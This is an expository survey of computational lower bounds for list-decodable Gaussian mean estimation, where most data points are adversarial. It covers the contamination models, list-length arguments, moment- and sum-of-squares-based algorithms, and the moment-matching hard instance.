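# Computational lower bounds for learning when most of the data are adversarial

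## Estimating a mean when most of the data are adversarial

In list-decodable mean estimation, a learner receives a large set of points in d-dimensional space. A fraction α of them, less than half, are drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and the rest can be anything. The learner must return a short list of guesses at the distribution's centre, at least one of which must be close. Researchers know how close the best guess can be in principle. Every known algorithm that achieves this accuracy needs resources that grow like d raised to a power of order log(1/α), and theorems called computational lower bounds suggest that no efficient algorithm can do much better.

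### The contamination model

The mean is easy to estimate from clean data. Suppose n points are drawn independently from N(μ, I), the d-dimensional Gaussian distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation one in every direction. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) recalls that the average of the points lies within about √(d/n) of μ and that no estimator improves on this rate. For d = 1,000 and a million points, the error is about 0.03. But a single bad point, if it is far enough away, can move the average arbitrarily far from μ.

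Statisticians have studied outliers since the 1960s, mostly assuming that the bad points are a minority. In one dimension, the median works well. In many dimensions, its simplest extensions become less accurate as the dimension d grows, and the better ones are intractable to compute in general. The first polynomial-time methods whose error does not grow with d appeared in 2016, and they also require a majority of good points.

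To model data that are mostly bad, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, call a dataset α-pure if a fraction α of its points are independent draws from the good distribution. The other points can be arbitrary. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*, state explicitly that an adversary with unlimited computing power may look at the good points before placing the bad ones.

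This adversary can add points but cannot delete or move the good ones. In a weaker version, Huber's contamination model, the adversary picks a distribution for the bad points without seeing the sample. A problem that is hard against the weaker adversary is also hard against the stronger one, so a lower-bound proof can draw the bad data at random from one suitably chosen distribution.

### Why the answer has to be a list

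When α = 1/10, the data could be 10,000 points that form ten round clouds of 1,000 points each, with centres hundreds of units apart. One cloud is a genuine sample from a Gaussian, and the adversary drew the other nine from the same Gaussian shifted to different centres. Nothing in the data distinguishes the genuine cloud, and collecting more points would only make all ten clouds denser. If each cloud is equally likely to be the genuine one, a single estimate of the mean is right at most one time in ten. A list guaranteed to contain a good estimate needs an entry near each of the ten centres, which means 1/α entries. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) points out that a single estimate can already fail at α = 1/2, where the data can form two such clouds.

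No adversary can force the list to be much longer than this. Chen and colleagues give a version of the argument, which goes back to Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart. Suppose the dataset is so large that it can be treated as a probability density D. A location m can be the true mean only if D is everywhere at least α times the density of N(m, I), since otherwise an α-fraction of the data could not be draws from that Gaussian. Now suppose, with α = 1/10, that 40 such locations existed, each more than 10√log(1/α), or about 15 units, from every other. Assigning each point in space to its nearest location gives 40 regions. At this separation each Gaussian has at least half of its probability inside its own region, so D must put at least α/2, or 5%, of its mass there. The 40 regions would then hold at least 200% of the mass, which is impossible. In general, fewer than 4/α possible means can be this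 far apart, so a list of as many of them as possible has an entry within that distance of every possible mean. This argument proves that the list exists but doesn't give a fast way to find it.

A short list is easy to produce if its error can grow with d. For example, 44 data points picked at random from the ten clouds form a short list that includes a genuine point with probability 99%. But a typical draw from N(μ, I) lies about √d from μ, which is 32 units when d = 1,000. The interesting guarantees are those in which the error depends on α and not on d.

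The ten clouds show why a list is necessary, but they make a poor attack on an algorithm because clouds that far apart are easy to find. Charikar and colleagues explain that bad points resembling the good ones can bias the answer only a little, while bad points that bias it a lot end up looking different, so an algorithm can separate them out. The difficult cases lie in between. Charikar and colleagues also note that a list is more useful than it may sound, since on the order of log m points known to be genuine should be enough to choose among m candidates.

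Coding theorists had used lists decades earlier, for messages too garbled to decode uniquely. Balcan, Blum and Vempala brought the idea to clustering in *A Discriminative Framework for Clustering via Similarity Functions*, a 2008 conference paper. The full version, *Clustering via Similarity Functions*, gives an example with documents on tennis, soccer, theoretical computer science and AI. Someone who knows only that there are three clusters cannot tell whether to merge the two sports or the two kinds of computing. The bounds from this early work held only for a small share of adversarial data, and the lists became too long to be useful in high dimensions. Charikar and colleagues made the model useful for high-dimensional statistics, with an efficient algorithm that works for any α with an error of roughly 1/√α. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart then asked how much better one can do if the good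 data are known to be Gaussian, and the lower bounds start from that question.

### Moments and total variation distance

The k-th moment of a distribution on the line is the average of x to the power k. For the standard Gaussian N(0, 1), the first six moments are 0, 1, 0, 3, 0 and 15. In d dimensions, the k-th moment along a direction is found by projecting the points onto a line in that direction. Knowing the k-th moments along all directions is equivalent to knowing the averages of all products of k coordinates. With d = 1,000, there are 1,000 first moments, about 500,000 second moments, about 167 million third moments and about 42 billion fourth moments. The count grows roughly as d to the power k, and this growth accounts for much of the computation needed for learning in this setting.

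Algorithms use high moments despite their drawbacks because these moments are sensitive to small groups of distant points, as Diakonikolas and colleagues explain. Suppose 1% of a dataset sits 5 units from the centre of the rest along some line. Those points add 0.05 to the first moment and 0.25 to the second, changes that are easy to miss or mask. They add 6.25 to the fourth moment and about 156 to the sixth, which are 3 and 15 for a standard Gaussian. When the genuine data are the 1%, algorithms can use these large increases to detect them.

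Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If a single sample is equally likely to come from either of two distributions at distance t, the best guesser identifies its source with probability (1 + t)/2. For two Gaussians with unit variance, the distance depends only on the gap between their means. It is 0.38 for a gap of one unit, 0.68 for two and 0.95 for four.

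The best achievable error with a list of length polynomial in 1/α is of order √log(1/α), which grows without limit as α shrinks. Chen and colleagues stress that the total variation distance between the best candidate and the truth therefore approaches 1. A successful list narrows a search through 1,000 dimensions to a few small neighbourhoods, but it does not recover the good distribution.

Two distributions can have the same first few moments and still be far apart in total variation. A coin that lands on +1 or −1 with equal probability has first three moments 0, 1 and 0, the same as N(0, 1), so the two cannot be distinguished by the averages of x, x² and x³ alone. Yet the total variation distance between them is 1, because the coin produces only two values and a Gaussian draw hits either with probability 0. The lower bounds rest on a more elaborate version of this construction.

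### What counts as efficient

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. For d = 1,000, d² is a million and d³ is a billion, while the exponential 2 to the power d is about 10³⁰¹. Classical robust estimators that examine a fine net of directions take exponential time. Quasi-polynomial running times fall between the two, with an exponent that grows only logarithmically. For example, d to the power log₂ d is roughly 10³⁰ at d = 1,000. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would finish d³ steps in a billionth of a second and the quasi-polynomial count in about 25,000 years, but in that time it would complete only a negligible fraction of the exponential count.

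In list-decodable mean estimation, the exponent of d is of order log(1/α), so the complexity is polynomial in d for any fixed α. It becomes super-polynomial in d only when α shrinks as d grows. With α = 1/d, for instance, the exponent is of order log d. The fair comparison is with an algorithm whose complexity is polynomial in both d and 1/α, such as (d/α)².

| α | ln(1/α) | d to the power ln(1/α), for d = 1,000 | (d/α)², for d = 1,000 |
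|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.4 | 14,000 | 16 million |
| 1/10 | 2.3 | 8 million | 100 million |
| 1/100 | 4.6 | 7 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁰ |
| 1/1,000 | 6.9 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 10¹² |

At α = 1/10 the quasi-polynomial formula gives the smaller figure, but by α = 1/1,000 its figure is larger by a factor of about 500 million. These figures are idealised, since theorems about such algorithms give the exponent only up to a constant factor. If the true exponent were four times ln(1/α), the entry for α = 1/10 would rise to about 4 × 10²⁷. So "polynomial for fixed α" is correct but gives little indication of whether an algorithm is practical, and "quasi-polynomial" describes growth as good data become scarce.

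### Lower bounds when proof is out of reach

In computer science, an upper bound is an algorithm with a proof that it works within some resource limit, and a lower bound is a proof that algorithms of some kind fail within that limit. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) illustrates the need for lower bounds with the planted clique problem. Someone draws a random network, linking each pair of nodes with probability 1/2, then picks k nodes and links all of them to one another. The task is to find those k nodes. In a network of a million nodes, exhaustive search can succeed in quasi-polynomial time once k exceeds about 40. The known polynomial-time methods need k to be of the order of 1,000, the square root of the number of nodes. Decades of effort have not improved on that order of growth, but failed attempts cannot establish whether a better algorithm exists.

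The ideal result would be a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds. Such a proof seems out of reach because, as Wein explains, for statistical problems like these it would resolve P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

NP-hardness, the usual fallback in computer science, does not help either. It shows that a problem is hard on the worst possible input, provided P and NP differ, but statistical inputs are mostly random. For example, finding the largest clique in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, but finding a large clique planted in a random network is easy. Even in the contaminated setting, the good points are random draws, and a lower-bound proof typically makes the bad points random too. No current technique derives hardness on typical random inputs like these from the assumption that P differs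 from NP.

Two substitutes remain. The first is a reduction, which proves that a fast algorithm for this problem would yield a fast algorithm for another problem that experts already believe is hard on average. The second is a proof that no algorithm succeeds within a class broad enough to include most methods in use. Such a proof needs no unproven assumption, but an algorithm outside the class might still do better. For list-decodable mean estimation, the main classes are low-degree polynomials, sum-of-squares programs, and statistical-query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data.

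Evidence of this kind supports claims of an information-computation gap. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026), in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, use the term for a problem that requires either a long running time or many samples, although far fewer samples would in principle be enough for an accurate answer. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, describe the same gap using three zones. No method works in the impossible zone, an efficient method works in the easy zone, and in the hard zone between them the data contain enough information but no known polynomial-time algorithm can extract it. They list high-dimensional robust estimation among the problems where researchers have found a hard zone.

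When most of the data are adversarial, the smallest possible error in estimating a Gaussian mean is of order √log(1/α). It is not known whether any algorithm can achieve this error in time polynomial in both d and 1/α.

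## The smallest achievable error and what known algorithms pay for it

### A proof for finite datasets

Chen and colleagues' version of the density argument for a short list assumes so much data that the points can be treated as a smooth distribution. The original 2017 proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues works with a finite dataset, so it also shows how much data the problem needs.

The proof assumes only that draws from the good distribution rarely land far from μ along any given line. Let u be a distance such that, along any given line, a draw lands farther than u from μ with probability at most α/20. For a Gaussian with α = 1/10, α/20 is 0.5% and u is about 2.8. The Gaussian tail shrinks like exp(−u²/2), so u grows only like √log(1/α) as α falls.

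With on the order of d/α³ data points, the genuine points have nearly the same property. With high probability, in every direction, at most a fraction α/10 of them lie at distance u or more from μ. A location x is called plausible if some subset containing at least an α-fraction of the data is concentrated around x in the same way, meaning that in every direction all but a fraction α/10 of the subset lies within u of x. The true mean is plausible because the genuine points form such a subset. The adversary can make other locations plausible too, but each needs its own supporting subset.

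If two plausible locations are at least 2u apart, the subsets of data that support them share few points. Measured along the line joining the locations, every data point is at least u from one of them. A point in both subsets is therefore an outlier in at least one, and outliers make up at most α/10 of each subset. With α = 1/10 and subsets that each contain 10% of the data, the overlap is at most 0.2% of the data.

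Suppose there were 50 plausible locations, with every pair at least 2u apart. Their subsets would add up to 500% of the data. The overlaps between the 1,225 pairs total at most 245%, so the subsets together would cover at least 255% of the data, which is impossible. The same argument rules out 5/α such locations for any α. A learner can therefore build a list by adding plausible locations, each at least 2u from all the earlier ones, until none is left. The list will have fewer than 5/α entries, and every plausible location, including μ, will be within 2u of one of them.

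The guaranteed error 2u is 5.6 at α = 1/10, 7.0 at 1/100 and 8.1 at 1/1,000, so making good data a hundred times scarcer raises it by less than half. The data requirement is also modest: d/α³ points, up to a constant factor, which is a million for d = 1,000 and α = 1/10. The obstacle is the search, because checking a single location means looking for a suitable subset among an enormous number of them, and the locations fill a d-dimensional space. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe the method as an exponential-time algorithm.

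### Why short lists cannot do better

An adversary can force an error of order √log(1/α) on any learner whose list has length polynomial in 1/α, however much data and computing power the learner has. The adversary does this by building one data distribution that fits many different true means.

In Diakonikolas and colleagues' construction, the adversary picks many centres at distance r from the origin, in random directions. Random directions in high dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the centres are about 1.4r from one another. For every centre to be a possible true mean, the density of the data must be at least α times the density of the unit Gaussian around that centre. The smallest function that is at least as large as all these Gaussian densities is their maximum at each point. Rescaling it to total mass 1 gives a distribution that meets the requirement as long as the mass before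 rescaling was at most 1/α.

This leaves room for many centres, because the Gaussians overlap heavily around the origin. Where all their densities are below 1/(2α) times the density of N(0, I), the highest one is too, so this region uses at most 1/(2α), which is half the allowed mass. The other half is available for the regions where some Gaussian exceeds that level. When r is small, a Gaussian exceeds it only far out in the direction of its centre, where it has little mass, so each extra centre uses very little of the allowance.

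At α = 1/1,000, for example, half the allowance is 500. A Gaussian centred 2 units from the origin rises above the level only at points more than 2.1 units beyond its own centre, where it has about 1.75% of its mass. There is therefore room for about 28,000 centres (500/0.0175), and the data are equally consistent with each being the true mean. The centres are about 2.8 units apart, so no candidate can be within 1.4 units of two of them, and a list that guarantees an error below 1.4 needs at least 28,000 entries. The same calculation for other distances gives the following minimum list lengths, if d is large enough for the directions to be nearly perpendicular.

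| Guaranteed error below | Candidates needed at α = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1,760 |
| 1.4 | 28,000 |
| 0.7 | 90 billion |
| 0.35 | 2 × 10³⁶ |

The general pattern follows from the Gaussian tail. The probability that a draw lands more than log(1/α)/r from its centre in a given direction is roughly exp(−log²(1/α)/(2r²)), so the adversary can fit about exp(log²(1/α)/(2r²)) centres. If the learner's list may have (1/α)^p entries for some fixed p, the centres outnumber the entries once r falls below about √(log(1/α)/(2p)), and the learner misses some of them. Lengthening the list, say from 1/α to (1/α)¹⁰ entries, therefore shrinks the unavoidable error only by a constant factor.

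### What a longer list can buy

The construction shows that high accuracy requires a very long list, but not that a list of that length is enough. Before 2025 nobody knew whether an error as small as 0.01 was possible with any list whose length did not depend on d. The obvious method surrounds each entry of a rough list with a fine grid of candidates, but the size of the grid grows exponentially with d.

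Earlier methods, whatever their running time, looked for a subset of the data that shares enough points with the genuine ones. Chen and colleagues observe that this cannot give high accuracy in general, because the shared points may be unrepresentative of the good sample. For instance, the top tenth of a Gaussian sample along some direction has a mean about 1.75 standard deviations from the centre. Using a different method, they prove that the list length needed for error ε, when d is large, is exp(Θ(log²(1/α)/ε²)), so halving the error multiplies the exponent by four. Here Θ means that the exponent is correct to within a constant factor.

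The proof starts from the same nearest-candidate regions as the density argument. Let q be the probability that a draw from the Gaussian around a candidate lands in that candidate's own region. As before, the data have at least αq of their mass in that region, so the q's of all the candidates sum to at most 1/α. But if thousands of candidates are one unit apart in high dimensions, nearly every draw may land closer to some other candidate than to its own. Each q is then tiny instead of at least one half, and the sum no longer obviously grows with the length of the list.

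To show that it does grow, Chen and colleagues compare q with p, the probability that a candidate lies further than all the others in the direction of a random vector drawn from N(0, I). The p's add up to 1. When the candidates are at least ε apart, each candidate's region, shifted so that the candidate sits at the origin, contains every vector in whose direction that candidate lies furthest, and also everything within ε/2 of those vectors. So q is at least the probability of this enlarged set.

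By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a half-space gains the least probability among all sets of equal probability when each expands by the same distance. A half-space with probability one in a million grows to about 10.5 in a million when its boundary moves by half a unit. Suppose a million candidates were one unit apart and equally likely to win. Their q's would add up to at least 10.5, and with α = 1/10 they would need at least 105% of the data. More generally, with L equally likely candidates, the sum of the q's is at least of order exp(cε√log L) for some constant c. This sum exceeds 1/α once log L is greater than a constant times log²(1/α)/ε².

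The candidates need not be equally likely to win, though. If the probabilities were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, enlarging the sets would gain very little, however long the list. Chen and colleagues rule this out with Sudakov's minoration inequality, which implies that when a long list of candidates is well separated, the winner lies far out in the random direction on average. The average could not be this large if a few candidates won most of the time, so the winning probabilities must be spread over many candidates. Applying this argument once at separation ε would give a weaker exponent of log⁴(1/α)/ε⁶. They get the sharper exponent by starting at a separation of order √log(1/α) and halving it repeatedly, bounding the growth of the list at each step.

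The same paper gives an algorithm that outputs a list of the right length. It first runs an existing algorithm to get O(1/α) rough locations. Around each, it uses high moments to remove bad points and find a subspace that nearly contains μ and whose dimension does not depend on d. It then searches a fine grid in the subspace for points around which some weighted α-fraction of the data has nearly Gaussian moments.

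The algorithm needs about d^(C·log²(1/α)/ε²) samples, for some constant C, plus a second term that does not involve d but is doubly exponential in log²(1/α)/ε². The running time has the same form, with a slightly larger second term. If α and ε are fixed, the exponent of d is constant, so both the sample size and the running time are polynomial in d. Chen and colleagues motivate the problem with α = 0.25 and ε = 0.01, for which log²(1/α)/ε² is about 19,000. The step that finds the subspace already uses moments of order up to 200 times that number, or about 3.8 million. The result settles how the sample size and running time grow with d, but the algorithm is very far from usable at this accuracy.

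If ε stays fixed while α shrinks and d is large, no algorithm can run in time polynomial in 1/α, because writing down the list takes longer than that. For an error of order √log(1/α), the list needs only O(1/α) entries, so any difficulty in reaching that error efficiently comes from finding the candidates, not from their number.

### From the variance to high moments

The efficient algorithm of Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant uses only the first two moments of the data, and its error is about α^(−1/2). A group that makes up a fraction α of the data and lies m units from the rest adds about αm² to the variance in that direction, which is noticeable only when m exceeds α^(−1/2). Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that the average of a dataset can be this far from the true mean while the variance looks normal in every direction.

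The same displacement has a larger effect on higher moments. The group adds about αm^(2k) to the moment of order 2k, which becomes noticeable once m exceeds α^(−1/(2k)). The 2017 algorithm achieves an error of α^(−1/(2k)), up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on k, by examining degree-k polynomials in the coordinates of the data. The variance of such a polynomial involves moments up to order 2k.

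The algorithm averages the data and searches for a degree-k polynomial whose mean or variance over the data is larger than it would be under a unit Gaussian centered at that average. This means finding large eigenvalues of a matrix with about d^k rows and columns, or a million of each for d = 1,000 and k = 2. If no such polynomial exists, the average is already close to μ. If one exists, its values separate some of the data from the rest.

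When most of the data are good, an algorithm can discard the points with extreme values, but when most are bad, the values may form several clusters, and the algorithm cannot identify the genuine one. It therefore applies what Diakonikolas and colleagues call a multifilter, which produces several possibly overlapping subsets, at least one of which has a larger share of good points than before. The algorithm repeats this step on the subsets and finally returns O(1/α) candidates.

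A further difficulty with polynomials of degree two or more is that their variance on the good data can depend on the unknown mean. In one dimension, the variance of x under N(μ, 1) is 1 whatever μ is, but the variance of x² is 2 + 4μ². An unexpectedly large variance may therefore come from bad points, or it may only mean that the current estimate of μ is wrong. Much of the 2017 paper deals with this ambiguity. Its algorithm plugs sample points into a related polynomial one at a time, which either confirms that the variance on the good data is acceptable or reveals another way to split the dataset.

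The method uses d^(O(k)) times a polynomial in 1/α samples and runs in time (d/α)^(O(k)) for fixed k. It can therefore achieve an error of any fixed small power of 1/α in polynomial time. For example, k = 5 is enough for an error of about α^(−1/10). Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest that the method may be practical for small k.

An error smaller than every fixed power of 1/α requires k to grow as α shrinks. At k = ln(1/α), the factor α^(−1/(2k)) equals √e, about 1.65, for every α. Raising k further gains almost nothing, and other factors in the error bound begin to dominate. A related bound in the same paper, for separating mixtures of Gaussians, gives these factors explicitly as √k·(k + log(1/α)), times a smaller term. With k of order log(1/α), they come to roughly log^(3/2)(1/α), the error that the 2017 algorithm guarantees with complexity (d/α)^(O(log(1/α))). Diakonikolas and colleagues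 expected that an adaptation would achieve √log(1/α) but did not prove it.

A simpler algorithm achieved the optimal order five years later. *List-Decodable Sparse Mean Estimation via Difference-of-Pairs Filtering* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) focuses mainly on means with few non-zero coordinates, but its technique also works for arbitrary means. The algorithm subtracts data points from one another, because if x and y are both genuine, x − y has mean zero whatever the unknown μ is. However, genuine pairs are scarcer than genuine points. At α = 1/10, only about 1% of pairs consist of two genuine points.

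The algorithm then looks for a direction in which the k-th moment of the differences is too large for genuine pairs, and it removes differences at random, favouring those that contribute most to the excess. Most of the pairs removed this way are bad. Checking every direction is infeasible in general, so the algorithm uses sum-of-squares proofs, which show that a quantity is never negative by writing it as a sum of squared polynomials. For Gaussian data, such a proof bounds the k-th moment in all directions at once, and a computer can search for these proofs efficiently. If no such proof exists for the remaining differences, the search yields a polynomial whose average over them is larger than it could be over genuine pairs, and the algorithm uses this polynomial to decide what to remove. Finally, the algorithm converts the surviving differences back into groups of points and outputs the mean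 of one group.

Each run returns one estimate, which is accurate with probability of order α, so O(1/α) runs produce the list. The error is at most of order √k·α^(−C/k) for some constant C. When k is a suitable multiple of log(1/α), the second factor is constant and the error is of order √log(1/α). Chen and colleagues attribute this guarantee, with d^(O(log(1/α))) samples, to the 2022 paper and use its algorithm as the first stage of their own.

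An earlier sum-of-squares method also gets close to the optimal error, with accuracy similar to the 2022 algorithm's, as Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge. But its running time is polynomial in n^k·d^k, compared with n·d^k for the 2022 algorithm. Because n is about d^(O(k)), the exponent of d in the older method is of order log²(1/α). At α = 1/1,000, log(1/α) is about 7 and its square about 48, so the newer algorithm is far faster. Still, no known method that reaches an error of order √log(1/α) has brought the exponent below order log(1/α). The number of samples the 2022 algorithm needs also grows as d to a power of order log(1/α), whereas the exponential-time search needs only about d/α³ samples.

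### What the errors amount to

The table compares the three growth rates without constant factors. Actual guarantees can be several times larger. For example, the exponential-time method's guarantee is 5.6 at α = 1/10.

| α | α^(−1/2), from the variance | log^(3/2)(1/α), 2017 algorithm | √ln(1/α), the optimal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.001 | 32 | 18 | 2.6 |

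An error of 3 is large even when d = 1,000 and a typical draw is 32 units from its own mean. Those 32 units are spread over a thousand directions, about one unit in each, while the error lies along a single line. Two unit Gaussians with means 3 units apart have a total variation distance of 0.87, so they share only 13% of their mass. Someone who knew both distributions could correctly guess which one a single draw came from 93% of the time.

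The first and last columns differ considerably at α = 0.01. Two Gaussians 10 units apart share less than one part in a million of their mass, while two that are 2.1 units apart share more than a quarter. In the middle column, the 2017 algorithm's better growth rate makes little difference until α falls below about 0.01. These figures omit constants, so they don't give a precise crossover point.

These errors also determine how far apart clusters must be for list decoding to separate them. Suppose the data come from K Gaussian clusters of equal size. Each cluster can be treated as the good data with α = 1/K, so a list-decoding algorithm produces a candidate near every cluster's mean. Assigning each point to its nearest candidate then recovers the clusters, provided that their means are much further apart than the error. For example, if there are 100 clusters and the error is 10, the means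 must be far more than 10 units apart.

Diakonikolas and colleagues used this connection to improve on a polynomial-time method from 2002 that needed a separation of about K^(1/4). For any fixed ε > 0, their method handles a separation of order K^ε in polynomial time. It can also handle a separation as small as roughly log^(3/2) K, but its running time then includes a factor of about K^(log K). With unlimited computing time, a polynomial number of samples is enough once the separation is of order √log K.

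## The hard instance: bad data that hide the good data's mean

In the examples so far, the adversary planted decoys, so that any of the ten clouds or thousands of overlapping Gaussians could have been the genuine data. Against a learner with limited computing power, the adversary can instead leave the good data off-centre along one secret direction and arrange the bad data so that the whole pool looks like a single clean Gaussian centred at zero. An exhaustive search would still find the good data, but the usual summary statistics do not help locate them. The lower bounds for statistical queries, low-degree polynomials and sum-of-squares programs all start from this instance.

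### One secret direction

The construction begins with a random unit vector v, which the learner does not know, and puts the true mean at μ = mv. The number m is the displacement that the adversary wants to hide. The good points come from N(mv, I). A bad point is standard Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to v, and its position along v comes from a distribution E of the adversary's choice. Along v, the pool therefore follows

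A = αN(m, 1) + (1 − α)E,

and in all perpendicular directions it follows N(0, 1). The adversary chooses E so that the first k moments of A equal those of N(0, 1). It only has to add points from a fixed distribution, without seeing the sample, so the instance fits Huber's weaker contamination model.

The match along v extends to the whole d-dimensional space. If we rotate the axes so that v is one of them, any product of up to k coordinates is a power of the v-coordinate times powers of the other coordinates. The power of the v-coordinate has the same average as under a Gaussian, and the other coordinates are Gaussian and independent of the v-coordinate. So every polynomial of degree at most k in the original coordinates has the same average as under N(0, I). With k = 4 and d = 1,000, all 42 billion fourth moments agree with those of clean data, so they carry no information about v.

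The pool's average is zero, which is a distance m from the true mean μ. Guessing at random does no better. A random direction in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to v, so a guess of length s in that direction lies about √(m² + s²) from μ. Projecting the data onto each direction in a fine net would reveal v, because the pool is not exactly Gaussian along v, but this takes exponential time.

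### How far the good data can move

Matching the first moment is easy. The bad points need an average of −αm/(1 − α) along v to cancel the good points' contribution. If α = 0.01 and m = 9.9, for example, that average is only −0.1.

The second moment sets the first limit on m. The good points contribute α(m² + 1) to a total that must equal 1, so the second moment of the bad points has to be (1 − α − αm²)/(1 − α). No distribution has a second moment smaller than the square of its mean, which gives

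(1 − α − αm²)/(1 − α) ≥ α²m²/(1 − α)².

Multiplying by (1 − α)² and collecting terms gives αm² ≤ (1 − α)², or m ≤ (1 − α)/√α. For α = 0.01, the bound is 9.9. When m equals this bound, every bad point has coordinate −0.1 along v.

The means and variances of this pool look clean, but its fourth moment along v is about 102, against 3 for a standard Gaussian.

Every even moment gives a similar limit. For even k, the k-th moment of N(0, 1) is (k − 1)!!, the product of the odd numbers up to k − 1. The good points contribute at least αm^k to the pool's k-th moment, and the bad points cannot reduce it, because even powers are never negative. Hence αm^k ≤ (k − 1)!!, and m is at most ((k − 1)!!/α)^(1/k).

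This cap is simple but loose. The k-th moment of N(m, 1) is larger than m^k, and for k = 4 it is m⁴ + 6m² + 3. Using the full expression lowers the cap at α = 0.01 from 4.2 to 3.8. Other polynomials do better still. If q is any polynomial of degree at most k/2, then q² is never negative and has degree at most k, so its average over the pool must be the Gaussian one. The good points' share cannot exceed that total, so

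α · (average of q² under N(m, 1)) ≤ average of q² under N(0, 1).

Conversely, a classical theorem about moment sequences shows that if the inequality is strict for every non-zero q of degree at most k/2, then some distribution E completes the match. The largest m an adversary can hide is therefore the solution of an eigenvalue problem. For k = 2 the solution is the limit already derived, and for k = 4 it satisfies m⁴/2 + 3m² = (1 − α)²/α. The table gives the largest m for α = 0.01, and the number of distinct k-th moments a defender would have to examine when d = 1,000.

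| k | Simple cap on m | Largest m that any E can hide | k-th moments for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 | 9.90 | 500,500 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 3.36 | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 6 | 3.4 | 2.23 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 8 | 3.2 | 1.75 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.47 | 2.9 × 10²³ |

Moving from second to fourth moments cuts the largest hidden displacement by about two thirds. The step from eighth to tenth cuts it by only a sixth, even though the number of moments grows more than ten-thousandfold.

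The simple cap is lowest at k = 10, where it is close to √(2 ln(1/α)), and then rises. For α = 0.01, this expression equals 3.03. When μ is this far from zero, the density of the good points at μ equals the density that a clean pool would have there. If μ were any farther out, the good points alone would make the pool too dense around it. The exact values in the third column are well below 3.03, so 3.03 is not a lower bound on what a defender can achieve.

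The adversary can make detecting a displacement require higher moments, but cannot hide it from a check of every moment. The good points' share of the density along v, divided by the density of N(0, 1), is α·exp(mx − m²/2). For any positive m, this ratio exceeds 1 once x is large enough. For m = 1.47 and α = 0.01, the good points alone are more numerous than a clean Gaussian allows beyond x = 3.9.

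### Hiding a displacement from many moments

The same inequality shows how much an adversary can always hide. Averaging q(x)² under N(m, 1) is the same as averaging q(x + m)² under N(0, 1), so the question is how much a shift by m can inflate a polynomial. Under N(0, 1), differentiating a polynomial of degree at most k/2 multiplies its root-mean-square size by at most √(k/2). Writing q(x + m) as a Taylor series in the derivatives of q, and adding up their sizes, shows that the shift inflates q by a factor of at most exp(m√(k/2)). The average of q² then grows by at most exp(m√(2k)). The inequality holds for every q if this factor is below 1/α, which means that the adversary can match k moments whenever

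m < ln(1/α)/√(2k).

When k is about ln(1/α), the right-hand side is about 0.7√ln(1/α), which is within a constant factor of the optimal error. A defender who wants to get that close using only moments must therefore use moments up to an order proportional to log(1/α), as the best known algorithms do.

For large k, the caps also fall roughly as ln(1/α)/√k, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor. At k = 100 and α = 0.01, the k-th moment alone caps m at 0.54, and the adversary can hide a displacement of at least 0.33. Ruling out a displacement of ε requires moments of order log²(1/α)/ε², the same growth rate as in the high-accuracy algorithm of Chen and colleagues.

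### An explicit distribution for the bad points

The argument so far proves that E exists without showing its shape. E could be as spiky as the point mass at −0.1, but the first lower-bound proofs needed a pool whose density stays comparable to a Gaussian's. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore construct E explicitly in their work on list decoding.

The construction starts with bad points that follow N(0, 1) along v. The displaced good points then make the pool's moments differ from those of N(0, 1), and a small correction to the density of the bad points makes them match again. The correction adds p(x)/(1 − α) on the interval [−1, 1], where p is a polynomial of degree k. Its k + 1 coefficients must satisfy k + 1 conditions, one for the total mass and one for each moment, so exactly one p works. The standard Gaussian density is at least 0.242 on this interval. As long as the correction never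 exceeds 0.242 in absolute value, the density of E is nonnegative and at most twice the Gaussian density everywhere.

For k = 2 the polynomial is

p(x) = −1.5αmx − 1.875αm²(3x² − 1).

The construction moves bad points from the ends of the interval towards the middle and shifts their average to the left. As m grows, the density first reaches zero at x = 1. With α = 0.01, this happens at m = 2.3, so the construction hides less than a quarter of the 9.9 units possible in principle.

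For larger k, Diakonikolas and colleagues write p as a combination of Legendre polynomials. There is one Legendre polynomial of each degree, and the product of any two different ones integrates to zero over [−1, 1], so each coefficient of p can be computed with a single integral. No Legendre polynomial exceeds 1 in absolute value on this interval, so |p| there is at most the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Most of the good points lie outside the interval, around m, where the polynomial of degree i can grow like (4|x|)^i. The coefficients are therefore of order α times a power of m. For m ≥ 1, this bounds |p| on the interval by a constant times α(2km)^k.

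Keeping this bound below a constant allows a displacement of c_k·α^(−1/k), where c_k is proportional to 1/k. Diakonikolas and colleagues deduce a stronger lemma from the bound, with a displacement of order (kα)^(−1/k), which is within a factor of 1.45 of α^(−1/k) for every k. The bound does not support this lemma when k grows along with log(1/α).

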